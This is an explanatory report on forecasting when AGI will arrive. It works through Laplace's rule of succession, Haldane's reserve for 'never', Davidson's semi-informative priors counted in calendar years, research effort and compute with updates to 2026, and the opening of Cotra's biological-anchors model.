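Forecasters who study AI systems have reached very different figures from Laplace's. The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 implies a yearly chance of AI matching the best human experts that is over twenty times Laplace's figure. Laplace's calculation uses only one fact about AI, that AGI has not arrived. If AI had made no progress since 2020, the estimate for 2027 would still be 1/72.

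Davidson deliberately left progress out. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was told each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that AGI did not yet exist. He meant that person's forecast as a starting point that other evidence could change. In his view, the omission made forecasts for the next few years too high, since the best AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. He suggested that anyone who could rule out AGI in those years should count them as failures in advance. Counting 2021 to 2025 as failures lowers Laplace's chance for 2036 from 20% to 14% (11/81). This adjustment can only lower the estimate, so it does not help if the evidence about AI systems suggests that AGI is close, as the AI Futures Project believes.

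Laplace recognized this limit, adding that the probability of a sunrise would be far greater for a person who understood what governs the days and seasons. Caves likewise thinks that observing a process is usually more useful than stating a prior precisely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) classifies Davidson's extension of the rule as an "outside view", based on the record of past efforts. The extension generally gives later dates than models built on technical trends, although some inputs narrow the gap a great deal.

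Sevilla and Erdil recommend their version as a quick rule of thumb for people with no better information. In 2026, few AGI forecasters are in that position, so the 12.5% is more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast.

### Reserving probability for "never"

Laplace's rule assigns zero probability to AGI never arriving, because the chance of t more failures after n failures, (n + 1)/(n + t + 1), approaches zero as t grows. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) explains the same result for the sunrise problem: under the rule, no number of sunrises can give the law that the sun always rises a probability above zero.

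In 1932, the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative to Laplace's rule, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau recovered and corrected in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023). Haldane assigned some probability to a law having no exceptions and applied Laplace's rule to the rest. One of their examples is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have found no exception up to 4 × 10^18, but Laplace's rule still gives the conjecture a probability of zero, while Haldane's rule makes it almost certain.

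For AGI, the law would be that every year of research fails. Let q be the probability set aside for it. After n failures, the probability of "never" has grown to q(n + 1)/(nq + 1), because "never" made those failures certain and Laplace's prior gave them a probability of only 1/(n + 1). The chance of success in the next year is

(1 − q) / ((n + 2)(nq + 1))

If q is 1/2, this simplifies to 1/(n + 2)², which is 1 in 5,184 for 2027. The table shows other values.

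| Set aside for "never" in 1956 | Probability of "never" at the end of 2026 | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Chance in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1% | 42% | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 89% | 0.16% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 95% | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 98.6% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Assigning a 1% probability in 1956 to AGI never arriving cuts the ten-year chance of AGI by two-fifths, and assigning 10% cuts it by almost nine-tenths. These cuts are so large because Laplace's rule assigns high probabilities to early success. It gave AGI a 98.6% chance of arriving by 2026, which makes 70 failures look like strong evidence for "never", so the results are not a good reason to think AGI impossible. An initial 20% probability of "never" rises to 94% by the end of 2020 under Laplace's rule, but only to 23% in Davidson's calculation with a first-trial probability of 1/300. He regards large shifts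 towards "never" as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

The length of a trial also matters here. With 20% set aside for "never", the chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 is 0.06% with monthly trials, compared with 0.7% with yearly trials. This time, 70 years of failures do not remove the difference, because each additional trial counts as further evidence for "never". Sevilla and Erdil conclude that, without other information, one cannot infer from the record of failures how likely it is that success is possible.

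The probability to set aside for AGI being impossible therefore has to come from other evidence. The statistician Harold Jeffreys suggested reserving some probability for each of two extremes, that every trial fails and that every trial succeeds, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes. For AGI, the first failure rules out the extreme in which every trial succeeds. Davidson thinks the probability of impossibility should be fairly small, because most experts consider AGI feasible in principle and humans prove that general intelligence can exist. He uses 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his most sceptical one. A forecaster might add more for a catastrophe or a permanent ban that prevents AGI, as two of Samotsvety's members did for catastrophes.

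Progress in AI should lower the probability that AGI is impossible, but under Haldane's rule that probability can only rise until AGI arrives. An initial probability of 1% grows to 40% by the end of 2020 and 42% by the end of 2026, even though AI systems learned to complete increasingly long tasks between those dates.

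## Davidson's semi-informative prior counted in calendar years

Laplace's rule gives AGI an even chance in the first year of research, and general knowledge about technology has no way into the calculation. In March 2021 Davidson published a generalisation in which the even chance is only one possible setting. A forecaster chooses four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, the chance of success on the very first trial. In Laplace's rule it is 1/2.
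- The number of virtual successes, which controls how fast repeated failure lowers the estimated chance. In Laplace's rule it is 1.
- The regime start-time, the date from which failures count. The usual choice is 1956.
- The trial definition, the unit for counting attempts.

Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior. Its inputs draw on general knowledge, such as how long ambitious projects tend to take, but not on the methods and achievements of AI research. In the calculations below, each trial is a calendar year. Davidson also defines trials by research effort and computing power, which raises his combined estimate for AGI by 2036 to 8%, about twice the calendar-year estimate.

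### The update rule

Laplace's rule begins with one virtual success and one virtual failure, and Davidson allows any number of each. Write v for the virtual successes and w for the virtual failures. The chance of success on the first trial is then v/(v + w), which he writes as 1/N. After n real failures the chance on the next trial is v/(v + w + n), and dividing top and bottom by v gives

chance on the next trial = 1/(N + n/v)

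With N = 2 and v = 1, this is Laplace's 1/(n + 2). Increasing either term in the denominator lowers the probability. N reflects how hard the task looked in advance, and n/v reflects the failures so far. The failures hardly affect the forecast while n/v is small compared with N, but they outweigh the forecaster's original opinion once n/v is much larger.

Davidson chooses v by asking which updates look reasonable. If a forecaster starts with a chance of 1 in 100 a year and then sees 100 failures, the yearly chance drops to 1 in 1,100 with v = 0.1, 1 in 200 with v = 1, and 1 in 110 with v = 10. He finds the update with v = 0.1 much too large, because even 50 failures are not very surprising at 1 in 100 a year, yet they would cut the chance to 1 in 600. He finds the update with v = 10 much too small, because 100 failures in a row have a probability of only about 37% and should lower the estimate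 further. He settles on values between 0.5 and 1.

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the report's academic reviewers, linked the number of virtual successes, v, to the evidence about AGI's difficulty. If AGI closely resembled one class of technologies that all took about equally long, a forecaster could be confident about its difficulty and use many virtual successes. If AGI only loosely resembled several dissimilar classes, the forecaster should use few. As v grows without limit, failures no longer lower the estimated annual chance of success, and the prior becomes exponential.

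With v = 1, the chance over several trials has a simple form. The chance of failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n) on the next trial and (N + n)/(N + n + 1) on the one after. Multiplying t of these fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (N + n − 1)/(N + n + t − 1) = t/(N + n + t − 1)

The median wait is N + n − 1 trials. A forecaster who set the first-trial probability at 1/300 in 1956 would therefore have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

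### The forecasts for 2036, from 2020 and from 2026

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures since 1956, or 20 since 2000, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. For N = 300 and a 1956 start, the formula gives 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or 4.2%. The first column of percentages below matches Davidson's rounded figures of 1%, 4%, 9% and 12%. The last two columns repeat the calculation from the end of 2026, with six more failures and ten years remaining.

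| First-trial probability | Start | AGI by 2036, from end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from end of 2026 | Median date, from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1956 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3095 |
| 1/300 | 1956 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/100 | 1956 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/100 | 2000 | 11.9% | 7.4% | 2151 |

Every forecast has fallen by exactly three-eighths. The numerator, the number of years left until 2036, has gone from 16 to 10, while the denominator is unchanged because it depends only on N and the number of years from the start to 2036. Almost all of the fall comes from the shorter window. With N = 300, the chance of AGI within the next ten years barely changed, from 2.68% at the end of 2020 to 2.64% at the end of 2026.

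The hazard rate falls so slowly that over a few decades this prior is close to an exponential one. With N = 300, the chance of AGI from 2027 through 2100 is 16.7%. It would be 18.1% if the yearly chance stayed at its 2027 value of 1 in 370.

### Which input matters

Davidson first tested the inputs by changing them one at a time and leaving the others at Laplace's values, which gave 20% for 2036.

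| Input changed | Values tried | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Regime start-time | 1800 to 2000 | 7% to 43% |
| Trial definition | Several, including one researcher's year of work | 14% to 71% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 and 1 | 11% to 20% |
| First-trial probability | 1/10,000 to 1/2 | 0.1% to 20% |

Davidson warns against trusting these levels, because three of the four rows keep a first-trial probability of 1/2. The 71% comes from counting each year of work by one researcher as a trial. Under Laplace's rule, a 71% probability implies about two and a half times as many trials between 2020 and 2036 as in all the years before, and he rejects this definition of a trial as unreasonable.

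In the table, only the first-trial probability can make the forecast very small, and it also controls how much the other inputs matter. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1800 to 2000 increases the forecast only from 3.0% to 4.8%, and raising the virtual successes from 0.5 to 1 increases it only from 3.6% to 4.2%. These effects are small because both inputs work by changing how much the failures count, and someone who expected a long wait learns little from 64 failures.

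### Where the first-trial probability comes from

To choose N, Davidson looks for classes of projects that resemble AGI in some respect, estimates how often their members succeed, and works backwards. In an invented example, a quarter of hard computer-science problems yield within 20 years. Then 20/(N + 19) must equal 25%, so N is 61. His real classes are these:

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | His view of its relevance |
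|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten under way, with fewer than half of one expected in ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
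| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved per year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The first class provides the lower limit. A first-trial probability of 1/3,000 gives a serious field only a 3% chance of reaching one of its central aims in a century, which Davidson thinks is too pessimistic given the record of physics, medicine and engineering. With 1/300 the chance is 25% in a century, and with 1/50 it is about 50% in 50 years. But all 11 examples are successes, and his cautious estimate is an attempt to correct for the missing failures.

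The next two classes provide upper limits. The chance that AGI arrives in a given year cannot exceed the chance that some development of that size arrives. If every ambitious project of 2020 received a high first-trial probability, the method would predict more transformative technologies than anyone expects.

From this he favours the range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, leaning towards the upper end, and names 1/300 if he has to pick one number. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. A factor of three either way from 1/300 gives 1/900 to 1/100, which is nearly his whole range. Going from 1/900 to 1/100 raises the forecast for 2027–2036 from 1.0% to 5.6%.

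Mathematical conjectures have the best data of the reference classes, but Davidson considers them the least like AGI. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, making gold from lead and flying to the moon. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the framework, describes the reference classes as one of its most important parts and warns that a different selection would greatly change the conclusions.

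The economist Robin Hanson, another academic reviewer, opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers with their assumptions at the start with papers where readers have to search for them. Davidson's four inputs are easy to find, but the detailed reasoning behind the most important one is in separate supplementary documents.

Hindsight is a further problem. In the discussion under the forum post *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, a reader defended Laplace's rule partly on the grounds that the Dartmouth researchers were optimistic. Davidson agreed that this was some reason to raise the first-trial probability, but not to anywhere near 50%. He also conceded that knowing AGI had not arrived might have influenced his range and made it too conservative. If so, the calculation counts the same failures twice, once in choosing the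 range and again in updating on them. In the extreme case, 1/300 was already the right yearly chance at the end of 2020, and only the six failures since then should lower it. The chance of AGI in 2027–2036 would then be 10/315, or 3.2%, instead of 2.6%. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about N.

A forecaster who cannot choose between the two ends of the range can give each some weight and update the weights as failures accumulate. Equal weights on 1/100 and 1/1,000 in 1956 become 39% and 61% by the end of 2026, because 70 failures are less likely under the higher rate. The forecast for 2027–2036 is then 2.7%, almost the same as for 1/300.

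### What the failures so far can show

In this framework, the long failure to build AGI is a weak reason to think it remote, though people often cite it. With N = 300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of success from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, or by about a fifth. With N = 1,000, they lower it by less than 7%.

A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1% needs 10/(N + 79) to be less than 0.01, so N must be greater than 921. Before any research began, that forecaster must have thought AGI would probably take more than nine centuries. Davidson likewise concludes that, within the framework, a very low forecast requires an initial expectation of hundreds or thousands of years. He allows that evidence outside the framework could also justify such a forecast.

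N cannot be less than 1, so with one virtual success and a 1956 start, the failures so far limit the chance for 2027–2036 to at most 10/80, or 12.5%, however optimistic the forecaster was at the outset. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives the same figure.

If a forecaster reserves some probability for AGI being impossible, a higher first-trial probability can lower the forecast. Davidson reserved 20% and calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 as of the end of 2020. It was 6.3% with a first-trial probability of 1/100, 7.9% with 1/50 and 5.9% with 1/10. With 1/10, as under Laplace's rule, the 64 years without AGI moved most of the probability to AGI being impossible.

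### Whether there was a first trial

In the comments on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the version of the same visual guide on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that AGI research had no clear-cut first trial. The reader argued that nobody can say which year it was, let alone give its chance of success or connect that chance to later years.

This is less serious than it sounds. With one virtual success, N and n enter the formula only through their sum, so starting earlier has the same effect as starting in 1956 with a lower first-trial probability. Moving the start from 1956 to 1945 adds 11 to a sum of 370. The median wait is N − 1, so the forecaster can set N from a view about how long such projects usually take, without an opinion about 1957 in particular.

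Very early start dates cause more trouble. People have always tried to automate their work, so an objector could start the count in 5000 BC. With N = 300, that cuts the 2020 forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%. But it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the 1990s. Davidson instead weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, scaled so that the years since 1956 average one trial each. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast is about 3%. Even a forecaster who starts with Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 and includes all those trials gets 5% to 7%.

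A later start date raises the forecast noticeably only if the first-trial probability is high. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the chance of AGI in 2027–2036 is 10/85, or 12%, for a start in 2000 and 8% for a start in 1956. With 1/1,000, the start date makes almost no difference.

### Whether the chance per trial can be constant

The same reader objected mainly to the assumption of a constant chance of success. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb, however many had worked on it. Inventors in the early 18th century might have managed it with immense effort, and a hundred years later expensive, short-lived bulbs were appearing. Once the materials and theory were good enough, success became nearly inevitable. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison tried thousands of plant materials as filaments, each with a similar chance of working. The first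 reader answered that Edison's search was a short part of a much longer history.

The first commenter is right about the history, but a forecaster who believes in such a threshold without knowing its date still has to spread probability over many years. Davidson therefore argues that one can drop the trials, keep the distribution of dates they produce, and ask whether its shape is reasonable. The shape is unreasonable in the early years, since the simple version makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI.

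To correct this, he supposes that AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own prior. Take two of them, and keep the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%, as in the simple version with N = 300. Each achievement then needs a 50% chance in 100 years, which means N = 100 for each. The chance that both are complete after t years is

(t/(t + 99))²

The cumulative chance of AGI is 0.01% after one year, 17.2% after 70 years and 20.0% after 80. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance for 2027–2036 is (20.0 − 17.2)/(100 − 17.2), or 3.4%, compared with 2.6% in the simple version. The yearly chance rises from 0.01% in 1957 to a peak of about 0.35% in the mid-2020s, then declines slowly.

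Requiring more achievements changes the forecast surprisingly little. Starting from the end of 2020, Davidson gets a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. He also simulated a sequential model, in which steps must succeed in order, at most one per year. With ten steps, the yearly chance stays low for longer and overtakes that of the simple version after about 50 years, after which the two stay within a factor of two of each other.

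The versions agree partly because they all assume the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely within a century because it requires a long chain of steps should lower that chance, and would then get a much lower forecast. Davidson thinks it is unreasonable to be confident in that view but gives it some weight.

The other assumption is that the forecaster knows only that AGI is unfinished, so the models allow for the possibility that a single step might remain. Knowing what remains can change the forecast drastically. If two independent achievements are still missing after 64 years, and Laplace's rule applies to each, the chance that both arrive by 2036 is 20% × 20%, or 4%. With three missing, it is 0.8%. These low figures depend largely on independence, which means that even a thousand earlier successes would give no reason to think the last three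 easy.

Another academic reviewer thought the sequential side of the problem deserved more attention, since a forecaster should recalculate the parameters after a breakthrough. The factor of two is therefore good evidence that the simple curve has an acceptable shape for a forecaster who cannot observe progress inside AI research, but it does not help one who can.

### Visible progress

Davidson listed as one of the framework's weaknesses that it leaves out evidence about AI systems. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 cut his combined estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, and Laplace's figure from 20% to 14%. In calendar years with N = 300, it cuts the estimate from 4.2% to 11/379, or 2.9%.

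He also described cases in which such a prior isn't worth using. One is forecasting the release date of the next iPhone if the company has already announced it. Another is forecasting the number of transistors on a chip, which has grown steadily enough to extrapolate. The AI Futures Project uses its models to try to measure and extrapolate progress towards AGI in a similar way. If the models succeed even roughly, they are preferable to the prior by his criterion.

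The prior is still useful as a starting point, as Davidson intended. With N = 300, the odds against AGI in 2027–2036 are 369 to 10, or about 37 to 1. To reach even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. The evidence must be about 17 times as likely with N = 100, and about 107 times as likely with N = 1,000.

Two independent observations, each six times as likely if AGI is near, would be almost enough for N = 300. Steady growth in the length of the tasks that AI systems complete might be one. However, observations of AI progress tend to share causes, so a second rarely adds as much evidence as the first. The two ends of the favoured range, 17 and 107, also differ by a factor of about six. One such observation would therefore roughly offset the disagreement about the first-trial probability, even though that disagreement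 looks enormous in the median dates, 2195 and 3095.

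## Davidson's prior counted in research effort and computing power

If each calendar year is one trial, 1960 and 2020 count equally, although far more people and computing power went into AI research in 2020. Davidson therefore ran the same prior with a trial defined as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever put into AI, and again with a trial defined as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation (compute) ever used to develop a single AI system. These are his chances of AGI by the end of 2036, as of the end of 2020.

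| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The low, central and high columns use first-trial probabilities of about 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100 per calendar year, with matching assumptions about how fast the inputs grow.

### Why percentages and not amounts

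Counting each researcher's year of work as one trial, the obvious way to measure effort, gives a result Davidson finds unreasonable. If the number of researchers grows 11% a year, about a tenth of all the work ever done takes place in the latest year. The update formula then pushes the yearly chance of AGI up towards 0.11/1.11, or about 10%, and holds it there even after a thousand years of failure.

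According to Davidson, counting in absolute amounts also puts nearly all the probability within one or two orders of magnitude of effort. With inputs growing exponentially, that range covers only about twenty years. He has no idea which order of magnitude AGI requires, so he wants a prior that spreads probability over many of them.

His argument for percentages also draws on a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. Technology then advances at the rate

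dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the productivity of present research. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly steady percentage rate, which fits the model only if φ is below 1. Then the level of technology, A, is proportional to R^m, where R is total researcher-years so far and m = 1/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, m is 2, and every 1% increase in R raises A by 2.01%, regardless of how much research has already been done.

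Davidson then assumes that every 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This is the weakest step because it rests on his impression that striking breakthroughs do not become more frequent with each further 1% of progress, and he offers no measurements to support that impression.

### Converting growth into ordinary years

A 1% trial needs its own first-trial probability, and there is no list of technologies from which to estimate it, so Davidson derives it from the calendar-year figure. He assumes that an ordinary field grows 4.3% a year, the average growth rate of the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. He then chooses the first-trial probability so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as it would with calendar-year trials.

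AI research grew faster. His preferred source, the AI Index for 2019, showed peer-reviewed AI papers increasing by 11.4% a year over two decades, and he used 11%. One year at that rate counts for ln(1.11)/ln(1.043), or about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years to the end of 2020 become 159 trials, and the sixteen years to the end of 2036 become 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300,

40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 8.0%

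Other estimates of the growth of AI research range from 3% to 21% a year, which gives results from 3% to 11%. If an ordinary field grows at 8.6% instead of 4.3%, the result is 5%.

The yearly chance in 2021 is 0.54% by this count, twice the calendar-year figure of 0.27%. If the field grows at a constant rate, it produces the same number of trials every year, so the accumulating failures slowly lower the yearly chance, as they do in the calendar version. The yearly chance rises only when growth speeds up enough to outweigh those failures.

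### Counting compute

Davidson counts compute from the amount that one dollar could buy in 1956. The largest training run by September 2020 was that of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, which took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations and cost about $4.6 million. Spending had risen by 6.7 orders of magnitude and the price of an operation had fallen by 11, so compute had grown by 17.7 orders of magnitude without producing AGI.

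Davidson needs an exchange rate between compute and research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute required for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years in AI roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median is 27.3 orders of magnitude above the 1956 starting point, or about 10^33 operations.

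Because 1% trials are so small, the formula for one virtual success can be written directly in orders of magnitude. If M is the median, x the growth so far and y the growth still to come,

chance = y / (M + x + y)

Davidson expected the price of compute to fall by two more orders of magnitude by 2036. Spending on the largest run might reach $100 million on a cautious forecast or $100 billion on an aggressive one, and his final calculation uses $1 billion. Growth from $4.6 million to $1 billion is 2.3 orders of magnitude. Adding the two from the fall in price makes y 4.3 and the chance 4.3/(27.3 + 17.7 + 4.3), or 8.8%. The chance is 6.9% with $100 million and 12% with $100 billion.

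In this forecast, compute grows 1.9-fold a year, almost exactly the average rate since 1956. At that pace, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 0.6%. If compute quadrupled that year instead, the chance would be 1.3%. The chance per order of magnitude would be no higher, but compute would grow by a larger fraction of an order of magnitude.

### Starting the count when brain-scale computing became affordable

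The 15% in the table is higher than 8.8% mainly because half of it comes from calculations with a late start date. Davidson's colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching the human brain takes about 10^15 operations per second. A machine that fast first became available for $1 billion around 2000, so starting the count then makes sense for someone who thinks AGI could not have been built without such machines.

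For compute trials, Davidson starts counting at 10^21 operations, enough to run a brain-scale machine for about two weeks. He reasons that developers would have to run the first AGI at least that long to find its faults. GPT-3 used 300 times this amount, so by 2020 developers had tried only 2.5 orders of magnitude without success, instead of 17.7.

Two of his calculations show how much this matters. Both take the median compute for AGI from biology. One uses the computation in a human brain over thirty years, 10^24 operations, and counts failures from 1956. The other uses an estimate of the computation in all of evolution, 10^41 operations, and counts from the late start. The evolution version requires 17 more orders of magnitude, and yet with $1 billion of spending it gives AGI the better chance by 2036:

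- Lifetime: 4.3 / (18.2 + 17.7 + 4.3) = 10.8%
- Evolution: 4.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 4.3) = 16.2%

Under the lifetime version, AGI had an even chance of arriving by the time training runs reached about the scale of GPT-3, so the fact that it didn't is strong evidence against that version. It is only weak evidence against the evolution version, which put the probability of AGI by then near zero.

The last calculation spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41, or 4% for each, and leaves 20% beyond. The chance by 2036 is then 15% with $100 million of spending and 29% with $100 billion. Davidson weights the four calculations equally and gets 11% with the cautious spending forecast, 20% with the aggressive one, and about 15% overall.

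A late start makes sense only if compute was the main obstacle, and a forecaster who believes that has little reason to count trials in calendar years. The 12% for calendar years with a late start therefore combines two views that fit together badly, and the 25% for researcher-years has the same problem to a lesser degree. Davidson's central estimate gives a late start only 15% of the initial weight, all of it on the evolution version of the compute rule.

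### Weighting the rules

No single definition of a trial is clearly right, so Davidson gives each definition an initial weight and updates the weights on the failure to build AGI by 2020. He argues that the updating is necessary, using the example of a button that either has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or never makes one. Someone who always keeps both theories at 50% gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, and so puts the chance of three silent presses at 0.75³, or 42%. But the same person thinks there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of three silent presses must be at least 50%, which contradicts the first figure.

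The update multiplies each rule's weight by the probability of no AGI by 2020 under that rule, then rescales the weights to total 100%. The initial weights below are Davidson's central ones, and the other columns follow from the formulas above.

| Rule | Initial weight | Probability of no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4.2% |
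| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% |
| Compute, exchange rate of five | 5% | 61% | 4% | 8.8% |
| Compute, human lifetime | 10% | 51% | 7% | 10.8% |
| Compute, evolution, late start | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16.2% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives 7.4%. Davidson's own calculation gives 7.5%, which he reports as 8%.

Updating the weights hardly changes the total, which would be 7.6% with the initial weights. Putting 10% on "impossible" lowers the total by about one percentage point, from 8.5%. Under Laplace's rule, the same 10% cut the chance by almost nine-tenths.

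The evolution rule starts with only 15% of the weight but supplies 2.9 of the 7.4 percentage points. Someone who rejects the biological comparison, or the late start that goes with it, should end up with an estimate nearer to 5% or 6%.

Davidson's estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 range from 1% to 18%. The low end uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and half a virtual success, leaves out trials defined by compute, and gives a 20% weight to AGI being impossible. The high end uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, puts most of the weight on late start dates, and assumes $100 billion of spending. He considers both ends quite extreme, because each combines several independent inputs that are all pessimistic or all optimistic.

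Davidson estimates a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. This assumes that from 2036 the number of researchers grows at 4.3% a year, spending on the largest run stays flat, and the price of compute halves every two and a half years. The average yearly chance is then about 0.5% up to 2036 and 0.2% afterwards. Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, gives about 11% by 2050 from the same curve.

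The mixture treats research and compute as alternative measures of progress, though both probably contribute. Davidson left a trial definition that combines them for future work. A rough version counts each ordinary year as a trial and adds the ordinary years from both inputs, about 2.5 from research and 3 from compute per calendar year. This gives 352 trials by 2020 and 87 more by 2036, for a probability of 87/(299 + 352 + 87), or 12%, compared with 8.0% and 8.8% when each input is used alone.

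### Checking the 2021 forecasts of research effort

Growth in the number of researchers has been close to the 11% a year that Davidson assumed. The 2025 AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, an increase of 9% a year. If growth is 9% throughout, his researcher-year estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 7.1%.

Publications are a poor measure of effort at companies that publish little, and they leave out research done by AI systems. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed suggests the amount of uncounted research may now be large. Suppose the number of researchers, including AI systems doing equivalent work, grew by 22% a year from 2027 instead of 11%. Cumulative research would at first grow more slowly than 22% a year, because most of it dates from the slower period. Over ten years it would grow about 4.3-fold instead of 2.8-fold,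 and the chance of AGI in 2027–2036 under this rule would rise only from 5.0% to 6.8%.

### Checking the forecasts of compute

The compute forecast was off by much more. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train and cost roughly half a billion dollars. That is about half of the $1 billion Davidson had expected by 2036, though the comparison with GPT-3's cost is loose because such estimates use different accounting methods. Compute had grown about 1,700-fold in five years, or 4.4-fold a year, which covers 3.2 of the 4.3 orders of magnitude he had expected by 2036.

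Suppose that no larger run took place before the end of 2026. The count of failures then rises from 17.7 to 20.9 orders of magnitude. If the largest run in 2036 is still the one he forecast, about 6.5 × 10^27 operations, only 1.1 orders of magnitude remain, and the exchange-rate rule gives

1.1 / (27.3 + 20.9 + 1.1) = 2.3%

The faster growth has lowered the estimate from 8.8% to 2.3%, because most of the expected trials have already happened and failed. There is no reason in 2026 to expect growth to slow that abruptly, so the 2036 figure needs revising too. The table shows three possibilities. The last column repeats the calculation for the whole mixture, with the weights updated to the end of 2026 and research effort growing at 11%.

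| Growth of the largest run, 2027–2036 | Largest run in 2036 (operations) | Exchange-rate rule | Evolution rule, late start | Whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year | 6.5 × 10^27 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| 2-fold a year | 5 × 10^29 | 5.9% | 10.5% | 4.6% |
| 4-fold a year | 5 × 10^32 | 11.1% | 19.0% | 6.5% |

A threefold error in the estimate for Grok 4 would change the second and third rows very little, because the rules depend only on the logarithm of that estimate.

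The third row is close to an upper limit. If prices fall as fast as Davidson assumed, about 18-fold in ten years, a run of 5 × 10^32 operations would cost nearly $30 trillion. The run in the second row would cost about $28 billion, which is between his central and aggressive forecasts for 2036.

Compute would have to grow almost threefold a year for the whole decade to return the exchange-rate rule to its original 8.8%. The mixture stays below Davidson's 8% even with fourfold growth, partly because ten years remain instead of sixteen.

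Like the calendar-year version, these rules don't take into account what AI systems can do. Under the exchange-rate rule, the 3.2 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and Grok 4 count only as failures, which lower the estimated chance per order of magnitude from 1 in 45 to 1 in 48.

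## Cotra's biological anchors and the spread over computing power

Two of the compute rules in Davidson's mixture take their medians from a report Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy the year before. Davidson asked what past failures imply about the next order of magnitude of compute, while Cotra asked how much compute a transformative model would need and when somebody could afford it. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* divides her model into these two questions. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster.

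### How much compute a transformative model needs

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. She adds one order of magnitude, in case artificial networks use computation less well than brains do. Her model therefore needs 10^16 operations for each second of human-speed thought. From existing networks she infers that it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The compute needed for training is then

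training compute = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the number of operations per second of thought, P is the number of parameters, and K and α come from experiments on how much data larger networks need. H is the effective horizon, the time a model must act before it can learn whether it did well. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 walk-through by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the examples of a slot machine, with a horizon of one second, and starting a company, where the horizon might be ten years.

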